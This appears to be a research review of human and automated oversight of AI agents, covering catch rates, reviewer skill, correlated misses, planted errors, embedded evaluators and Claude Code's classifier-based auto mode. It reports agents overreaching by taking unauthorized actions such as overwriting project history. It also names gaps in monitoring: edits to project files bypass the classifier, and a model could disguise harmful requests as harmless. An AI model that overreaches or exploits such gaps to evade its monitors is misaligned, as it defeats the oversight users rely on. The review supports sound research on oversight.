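The novice and the expert each catch seven harmful actions, but the novice flags about 40% of everything the agent does and the expert flags less than 6%. If the expert became as suspicious as the novice, she would catch about nine harmful actions and raise 170 false alarms. The novice would also raise 170 false alarms if he became as reluctant to flag actions as the expert, but he would catch only four harmful ones.

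The novice probably would not keep catching seven harmful actions. Only one in 58 of his alarms is real, compared with one in eight of the expert's. If a colleague needs ten minutes to check an alarm, the expert's alarms take about nine and a half hours and the novice's take 67. A team with nine and a half hours to spare would get through one in seven of the novice's alarms and find, on average, one harmful action. Before long his colleagues would stop reading his alarms, or his employer would stop letting him halt the agent. He might also start keeping his doubts to himself after being wrong so often. His false alarms therefore reduce the chance that somebody acts, which is the last factor in the catch rate.

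AI reviewers face the same trade-off. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested several models as reviewers of scientific code, using 47 changes with planted defects and 69 sound changes. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. The researchers chose the model that caught 46, although it also rejected 40 sound changes, the most of any model. This can make sense when another AI redoes the rejected work, but few human colleagues would put up with it. The chosen model also rejected two of the 46 defective changes for reasons other than the planted defect, so a suspicious reviewer can catch errors by accident.

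In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use signal detection theory to score how well people check an AI assistant's work, counting false alarms as well as hits. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a system that recommends an answer changes how much evidence an analyst considers enough, while one that helps the analyst weigh hypotheses leaves that threshold about where it would be without AI.

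### Which people rely on AI well?

*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) defines "appropriate reliance" as the share of cases in which someone accepts AI output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Researchers have looked for traits that predict appropriate reliance, with mixed results.

Attitude to AI is one of the best-supported predictors of how well people check its work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more skeptical half of this group missed fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more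 of the correct ones. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

A lower threshold would by itself produce more hits and more false alarms. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, and when errors are that common, flagging more figures tends to raise accuracy, so the skeptics' greater accuracy may not reflect greater skill. Two hypothetical people with the same sensitivity, about 1.1, illustrate the size of this effect.

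| | Trusting person | Skeptical person |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 34% |
| Accuracy when 4 of 7 items are wrong | 69% | 71% |
| Accuracy when 1 of 100 items is wrong | 80% | 66% |

The skeptics in the experiment found more errors, as an overseer should, but they may have been no better at telling errors from correct work. If so, they would mostly raise false alarms when overseeing an agent that rarely errs.

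Volunteers are probably less skeptical than average. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people who were more optimistic about AI were more likely to use it on a task, but how much they enjoyed thinking made no detectable difference. Together with Beck's result, this suggests that people who choose to use agents are more likely than others to miss errors. This is an inference from two experiments with short tasks, neither of which involved supervising an agent.

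Knowing about AI doesn't reliably make people more careful. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that people with higher AI literacy were more likely to abandon experts' advice after talking to an AI. But in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), people who were more aware of AI's limitations relied on it slightly less. Knowing where AI fails may help more than knowing about AI in general. But both studies measured how much people relied on AI, and someone who relies on it less can still reject what it gets right.

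*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) comes closer to measuring good judgment. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets had ten seconds or less to answer. They then usually received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. After adjustment for age, sex and other differences, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%. Knowledge of AI, experience with it and trust in it did not predict who followed wrong advice.

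The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this information made almost no difference to the comparison group. Overseers should respond to evidence of reliability as the cadets did. Military training may explain the difference, but the groups also differed in other ways. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the comparison group 52%, which is barely better than guessing, although practice scores did not predict errors. The researchers also surveyed the comparison group three years before the cadets.

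Rejecting good advice from a machine, known as algorithm aversion, can be as dangerous as accepting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of a civilian airliner. They report that cadets in their experiment rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and the comparison group in 45%. These figures probably overstate aversion because, judging by the number of trials, they seem to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change.

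In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) could not predict which of 140 radiologists would read chest X-rays better with AI, though one would expect skill in the subject to matter most. They tested years of experience, specialization in chest imaging, experience with AI tools, and accuracy without AI. Wrong AI predictions generally made the radiologists' own readings worse.

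Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. Using the same cases for both would have made the weakest radiologists appear to gain the most, because someone who does badly on a set of X-rays has usually been unlucky as well as unskilled, and will tend to do better on a second attempt with or without AI.

They measured how much AI changed each radiologist's performance, so a weak reader and a strong one who improved equally would count the same. Their result therefore doesn't mean that a novice is as good an overseer as an expert. Seniority seems to help when researchers measure final accuracy instead. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, found that junior clinicians using AI were less accurate than senior ones, though only after it adjusted for the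 type of scan.

Skill matters more for some errors than others. Beck's participants corrected 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who overlooked silent defects readily noticed when the agent's code visibly failed. The same overseer can therefore have high sensitivity to one kind of error and almost none to another. The blog's owner would notice an error message from the migration script immediately, but might never notice the missing accented comments.

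People inclined to think hard don't clearly do better. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants could question a language model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. They scored 71%, while the model alone scored 75%. Numeracy correlated weakly with accuracy, but neither numeracy nor scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers predicted the outcomes in the main analyses.

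In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 such questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. They scored 73% to 74%. Copying the model's answers would have scored 75%, a baseline Peh and colleagues call the "AI floor". The freelancers also became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. One would expect this from confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The models were from 2023, and newer ones may give people fewer contradictions to notice.

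Working with AI may also be a separate skill. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people's ability to work out what others know, want and believe predicted how well they did with AI, but not how well they did alone. Employers who test candidates only without AI could therefore overlook some good overseers.

### Volunteers and mandated users against the assumed overseer

None of these traits is unique to one group. Volunteers are probably more optimistic about AI, which should make them slower to flag an error, but some have learned an agent's weaknesses through long use. Mandated users include skeptics, people who don't care, and people who would have chosen the tool anyway. The invented values below show how differently each group could perform. The final row describes the overseer in the hosting company's safety case, who stops 95% of harmful deletions.

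| Overseer | Looks | Recognizes | Acts | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who trusts the agent | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 23% |
| Volunteer who has learned the agent's weaknesses | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 46% |
| Mandated user rushing to meet a target | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 7% |
| Skeptical, experienced mandated user | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 34% |
| Overseer assumed in the safety case | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 95% |

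With these values, both volunteers and the rushed user miss wrong actions mostly because they don't look at them. More training would do little for the rushed user, who opens only one run in five. The skeptical user looks often but needs more skill, and then more authority to act. A trusting volunteer catches more than a rushed mandated user and less than a skeptical one, so the ranking of the two groups depends on how many people of each kind they contain. Different values could also change the ranking. If the trusting volunteer looked at 10% of the agent's wrong actions instead of 40%, her catch rate would fall to 6%, below the rushed user's.

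Enthusiasts may know a tool's failures best because they use it all day, which is consistent with experienced Claude Code users interrupting the agent more often. But experience with AI tools did not predict which radiologists gained from AI, and a background in AI did not protect people in the aircraft experiment. Both studies measured experience broadly, so they could have missed the benefit of having seen a particular agent fail in a particular way.

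Reluctant workers can be defended similarly for their distrust, which oversight needs, and Beck's skeptics did miss fewer errors. But many of the workers who criticize AI on Glassdoor object to job losses or to being made to use it, and that resentment doesn't help them find a faulty line of code. A reluctant worker may even check the tool's work less often because she wants to be finished with it.

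If the three factors are equal, each has to be about 98% to reach the assumed 95%. An overseer can flag 95% of harmful actions just by being more suspicious, but would then flag more harmless ones too: about 30% of them for the expert in the first example, and about 80% for the novice. Flagging 95% of harmful actions and only 5% of harmless ones takes a d′ of 3.3. The people who decided on every action in Yan's experiment had a d′ of roughly 1.8, judging by their average rates. Neither volunteering nor a mandate can be expected to produce the assumed overseer, so a safety case that relies on one needs evidence about the people who actually do the overseeing.

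### From study participants to real overseers

Such evidence usually comes from recruited study participants and may not carry over to people supervising AI at work. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found that most studies of appropriate reliance used novices, and about a third simulated the AI. Participants may also check more carefully than they would at work because they know someone is watching.

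Recruitment also affects the result. More than half of Beck's participants had not taken the attitude survey, because the researchers recruited them later to fill empty places. These later recruits performed much like the AI enthusiasts. The people who did take the survey came from a sample chosen to match American adults in age, sex and ethnicity. A company that measured its catch rate on people like those surveyed and then hired whoever was available could therefore overestimate how many errors its overseers find. Both groups came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) warns that such workers may adopt and rely on AI more than the general population.

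The mix of errors can matter as much as the mix of people. If an overseer catches a share *r* of each kind of error, then

overall catch rate = sum of (share of errors of that kind × *r* for that kind)

Beck's participants would catch about 63% of errors if spelling mistakes, wrong cells and broken rules were equally common. But for an agent that rarely misspells anything, broken rules might make up 80% of errors and the other two types 10% each. The same people would then catch 0.80 × 31% + 0.10 × 77% + 0.10 × 82%, or about 41%. Errors will probably shift in this direction as agents improve, because obvious mistakes are the easiest to remove.

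Researchers can correct for such differences if they know how common each kind of error is in real use, but they also have to assume that people check the same way there as in experiments. That is doubtful, because errors are far more frequent in experiments. Four of Beck's seven scored figures were wrong, as were a quarter of the model's answers in Recchia's studies and seven of the 18 actions in Yan's. Finding a mistake every few minutes gives people a reason to keep checking that overseers of a reliable agent don't have.

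### When two reviewers miss the same error

A company might add a second reviewer to catch errors the first one misses. If each misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, 9% of errors (0.30 × 0.30) will get past both. But the misses aren't independent if two volunteers trust the agent's summary and leave the same logs unopened, or if two people with the same training are unaware of the same rule.

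Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a method for dealing with this from reliability engineering, where backup parts can fail together. The beta factor, β, is the share of one reviewer's misses that have a cause in common with the other's. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of errors, then approximately

P(both miss) = β*m* + [(1 − β)*m*]²

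If half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, the two reviewers together miss 0.15 + 0.15² = 17%, nearly twice the 9% the company expected. (Ghanem and Al-Bander's more exact version gives 17.6%.) A third reviewer of the same kind would lower the figure only to about 15%, and adding more could not bring it below 15%. If their misses were independent, three reviewers would miss 2.7%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model mainly to AI auditors built from the same components as the agents they audit, but people's mistakes coincide too. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that a reviewer's independence should be measured, and adds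 that a badly organized review can easily destroy it.

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Beck's participants missed 18% of spelling errors and 69% of rule-based ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the average person misses 43.5% of errors, and squaring that rate suggests that two people would both miss 19%. But squaring the rate for each kind separately gives about 3% of spelling errors and 48% of rule-based ones, so two people would both miss about 25% overall.

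A person and an AI can also share a blind spot. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the growths radiologists find hard to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI. If an agent mostly fails on cases that also confuse people, a safety case based on a person's usual miss rate will be too optimistic.

### Is a human reviewer still worth having?

Some people would say that none of this will matter for much longer, because human review adds little once agents outperform their reviewers. Good evidence supports part of this view. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and others, which found that people working with AI typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people try to tell correct advice from incorrect. In its model, people do better by accepting more advice when the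 AI is more accurate than they are, and even those who are bad at spotting errors can do well by accepting nearly all of it.

Overruling an AI improves accuracy only if it fixes more errors than it introduces, and an accurate AI makes few errors to fix. In the example of 1,000 actions, even the expert stops about seven harmless actions for every harmful one.

But accuracy gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake. If the expert's alarms block actions outright, they are worthwhile when a harmful action does more than about seven times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. For the novice's alarms, the threshold is about 57 times. Deleting the only copy of a blog easily exceeds the expert's threshold and perhaps the novice's, while a badly worded commit message exceeds neither. Human review is therefore most justified for the few actions that could do serious or permanent damage, and it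 can be worthwhile there even when the agent is better than its overseer at the work as a whole.

Competent oversight also depends on what the overseer knows that the agent doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that some of the success probably came from people answering the questions they already knew the answers to and deferring to the model on the rest. That advantage shrinks as models learn more. But the owner of a blog may still know that one database holds the only copy of ten years of comments, or that a customer has asked not to receive email, and even a more capable agent won't know either unless somebody tells it. Greater ability also doesn't help if the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, because it will only pursue that goal more effectively.

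## Can organizations select and keep better overseers?

If human review is worth keeping for the few actions that could do serious damage, organizations need people who are good at it. Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures that might help, most of which come from research on automation and attention. They did not test these measures, and few researchers have tried any of them on people who supervise agents. The best evidence comes from studies of pilots and airport screeners, and from short experiments with simpler AI tools.

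### Testing and licensing

Aviation regulators require people to show that they still have the skills they learned. In the United States, a pilot who wants to carry passengers must have made three takeoffs and three landings in the past 90 days. Applicants for air traffic control take an aptitude test before they train. Once qualified, a tower controller must have worked as one for at least three of the past six months, or show again that they meet the requirements. Airlines also send pilots to simulators, where an instructor can simulate an engine failure and watch how they respond. These checks mostly concern the second factor of the catch rate, recognizing that something is wrong.

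Nothing comparable seems to exist for people who supervise agents. The AI Act will require overseers to be competent but doesn't prescribe a test, and a physician's license certifies knowledge of medicine, not skill at finding an AI's mistakes. A license for overseers would also go out of date quickly, because an agent may get a new model several times a year. Pilots need a separate qualification for each type of large jet, but each type stays in service for decades.

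An employer could test people before giving them the job of supervising agents. Experience and attitude don't reliably predict who will do it well, so the most promising test is a sample of the work. Candidates would review agent runs containing planted errors, and the employer would count both the errors each candidate finds and the sound actions they reject.

Such a test has to be long, because luck affects a short one. Someone who catches 60% of errors in the long run will often score 11 points higher or lower on a test with 20 errors. The employer can estimate how much of a high score is real:

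expected real advantage = advantage in score × V(skill) / [V(skill) + V(luck)]

Here V is the variance, the square of the typical spread. Suppose that candidates' true catch rates typically differ from the average by 10 points. A candidate who scores 20 points above average on a test with 20 errors is probably only about 9 points better than average. If the test has 100 errors, the candidate is probably about 16 points better. But a test that mixes 100 errors with 300 sound actions takes nearly seven hours at a minute per action. A strict test would also leave fewer overseers, so each would have more actions to check and might look at a smaller share of them.

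### Planting errors in real work

Airports test their screeners on the job. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener decides on the bag, the software reveals the fake. This gives screeners threats to find and gives the airport a running measure of how many of these each screener finds.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, participants looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe's later experiments suggest that rarity mainly makes people more reluctant to report a target, and doesn't much affect their ability to tell targets from other objects. If so, planting errors in the work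 that overseers check should help them catch more real errors, but would also increase false alarms.

The extra work is moderate. Suppose that ten of an agent's 1,000 actions are harmful. To make one action in ten harmful, the company has to plant 100 more:

(10 + 100) / (1,000 + 100) = 10%

If Wolfe's figures applied here, the overseer would miss 16% of the harmful actions instead of 30%, but would have to do 10% more reviewing and would raise some extra false alarms. The amount of extra reviewing would barely change if the agent made mistakes less often. Even if it made none, 111 planted errors per 1,000 actions would be enough.

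Researchers, including Wiles and Beck, have often planted errors in AI output to measure how many of them people catch. But nobody appears to have published a trial in which a company kept planting errors for months to see whether its overseers stayed more attentive. Such a trial would be fairly easy to run with permission prompts. In its trial with paid testers, Anthropic changed only the text of one prompt, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. Planting errors in finished code is harder, because someone has to remove the bug even if the reviewer misses it.

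Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when an overseer misses a planted error, this could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results in performance reviews. Overseers would then have a reason to learn what the planted errors look like. If the planted errors were all dangerous deletions, overseers might become very good at spotting deletions and still miss a script that drops accented comments.

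### Changing the job

Other measures change how overseers work. Each should mainly raise one factor of the catch rate.

| Measure | Factor | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks and rotation | Looking | More staff, who need time to catch up on each run |
| A limit on agents per person | Looking | Less output per person |
| Protected time for review | Looking | Hours away from other work |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Recognizing | Slower decisions and annoyed users |
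| Regular work without AI | Recognizing | Lower output on those days |
| Authority to stop the agent without penalty | Acting | Some needless stops |

Having people judge a case before they see the AI's suggestion has the best experimental support. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues at Harvard tested designs that made people decide first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were shown the suggestion with an explanation. But they tended to dislike the designs that helped most, a problem Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Judging first also doesn't prevent all of these errors. The young people whom Kahn and colleagues compared with West Point cadets had already given their own answer, and they still followed wrong AI advice about 18% of the time.

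Writing a whole migration script before looking at the agent's would defeat the purpose of having an agent. But the owner of the blog could write down how many comments the new database should contain before she reads the agent's summary. If the agent had dropped the comments with accented characters, the totals would not match.

Monitoring jobs have long included breaks. European airports, for example, normally limit X-ray screeners to 20 minutes of continuous viewing. The evidence that breaks would help people who supervise agents is indirect. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Even if tiredness caused the whole decline and a break fully reversed it, they would still have missed 83% of those commands. Rotating overseers during an agent's long run has an added drawback, because the next person doesn't know what the agent has done so far.

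Limiting the number of agents per person could, in theory, help people catch many more mistakes. In the earlier example of a developer who checks agents in turn, cutting the number from six to two raises the chance of seeing a brief mistake in time from 25% to 75%. But it could also cut output by two-thirds, and nobody has measured how many agents a person can supervise before the catch rate falls sharply. A company could measure this by planting the same errors in the runs of people who supervise two, four and six agents.

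One of Passi and Singh's main recommendations is that organizations using agents make review part of the job, with its own time, training and staff, rather than an informal extra on top of a full workload. In workshops held by Faas and colleagues, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline answers and the AI's known weaknesses, and they wanted a clear explanation of their responsibilities and colleagues to consult. Faas and colleagues collected these needs and ideas but did not test whether acting on them helped people catch more errors.

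More time will not help much if people use it to confirm what the AI told them, as the freelancers in Recchia's study seem to have done.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration gave airlines similar advice in 2013, when it urged them to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. Because the evidence on deskilling is mixed, nobody can say how much practice an agent's overseer needs. But practice need not reduce output much. If an agent doubles a developer's output, working without it one day in 20 lowers the month's output by 2.5%. The developer could also spend that day redoing a job the agent has already done, and any differences would reveal mistakes by one or the other.

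Organizations can easily give overseers authority to stop the agent, and Passi and Singh explain what that authority should include. An organization should decide in advance who may halt a run, revoke the agent's passwords, demand a rerun or contest a result before anyone relies on it. No trial has measured how this affects the catch rate for agents, but the possible gain is easy to calculate because authority helps only with errors the overseer has recognized. In the invented comparison of volunteers and mandated users, if overseers always acted on the errors they recognized, the skeptical mandated user's catch rate would rise from 34% to 48%, and the rushed one's only from 7% to 10%. The promise of no penalty also has to cover needless stops, or overseers will wait until they are certain, which may be too late.

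### Reviewers with nothing to gain

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from approving an agent's work should oversee it. A team whose bonus depends on a launch has a reason not to open the log or report what it finds there. Good evidence for this kind of separation comes from outside AI. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year trial, Esther Duflo and colleagues put some of the factories under a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors falsely reported compliance much less often, and the factories polluted less. But the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the separation.

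AI developers recently started something similar at the company level. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access like that of its own staff, along with company equipment and a workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

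METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know where they have to trust METR, but they can't check its reasoning there.

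OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
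- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- **Transluce** has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** will study the inside of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

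Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the project and the choice of groups, but argues that the project falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

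These assessors did not choose the models and don't depend on a launch, but their independence has limits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet METR says on its website that its research uses access and tokens given to it by AI companies. Anthropic has also chosen Accenture as an evaluator, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI and so has an interest in their trusting AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report.

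These groups examine how a developer trains, tests and monitors its models. They could find a fault in a safety case, but they don't supervise agents in daily use, so they won't be there when a customer's agent deletes the only copy of a blog. An ordinary employer could copy some of the terms they work under. For example, it could pay reviewers and the team that runs the agent from different budgets, and let the reviewers note what they couldn't check when they give approval. But people with no stake in a project usually know less about it, and may miss an error that would be obvious to the team.

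### Letting software approve

A company can also hand most approvals to software, as Claude Code's auto mode does. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A classifier reviews most other actions, such as shell commands. It makes a quick first decision that leans toward blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it was going to block. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve. Human reviewers, who often start with the agent's summary, rarely have this protection.

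Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, and it blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had tried to solve the user's problem by doing something the user had not authorized. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.6, slightly better than the 3.3 someone would need to catch 95% of harmful actions while flagging 5% of harmless ones.

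The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed. Those may well be harder for the classifier to catch too.

Nobody measured how many of the 52 actions a typical user would have stopped. The number can't be estimated from the sample, which includes some actions because an employee stopped them, or from users' 93% approval rate. Other tests give some idea of how people and software compare, including a test of OpenAI's similar system in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

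| Reviewer | Harmful actions tested | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifier | 52 real overreaching actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code users at work | None | Not measured | At most 7% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 1,053 planted commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Paid testers | The same 1,053 commands | 86% | Not reported |
| People in Yan's experiment | Seven unrequested actions each | 40% | 6% |
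| OpenAI's reviewer | Invented cases of overreach | 10% | At most 0.9% |

Only the classifier and the paid testers were tested on the same commands. The classifier did much better, but this shows only that software can outperform people who have little reason to read the prompts. How the classifier compares with a careful person remains unknown. Anthropic says that for someone who reviews every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

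Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89% to 89.6%, because the two tended to miss the same commands. The classifier let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those (5%), compared with about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked.

Anthropic's data from real use also favor the classifier. Among sessions its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work, and a model judged the harm. These figures are therefore weaker evidence than the trial, in which the person and the classifier judged the same commands.

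When the classifier made a mistake, it had usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, without intending the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user is the best person to settle such cases, but if every doubtful case went to them, few people would still be reading carefully when an overreaching action came up. The classifier's quick first decision alone misses only 6.6% of overreaching actions, but it blocks 8.5% of ordinary ones. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 actions overreach. If the user had to decide on everything that the quick decision blocks and the careful one allows, they would get about 810 prompts, and on average only one would be for an overreaching action.

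The classifier does worse when requests are ambiguous. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many of them were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. The test concentrated on this known weakness, so the 81% figure, like the 17% figure, is not a general miss rate.

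Published figures for other systems often leave out misses. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier at Cursor, a maker of coding tools, blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted. Both figures measure how much the system disrupts users. Trębacz and colleagues do measure misses, but they warn that OpenAI's reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

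Software that handles routine requests could improve the remaining human reviews. In an example from OpenAI, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have required the user's approval. An automated reviewer approves 713 of these and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way to proceed in four of the refused cases, so the user handles only three. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar system that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built before auto mode existed. A small model approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

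Someone who gets three requests instead of 720 has time to read them, and a larger share of them is likely to be dangerous. Wolfe's results suggest that people would get better at both looking for danger and recognizing it, but nobody has published how often they catch dangerous actions among these rarer requests. The user also never sees the harmful actions that the software approves. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves.
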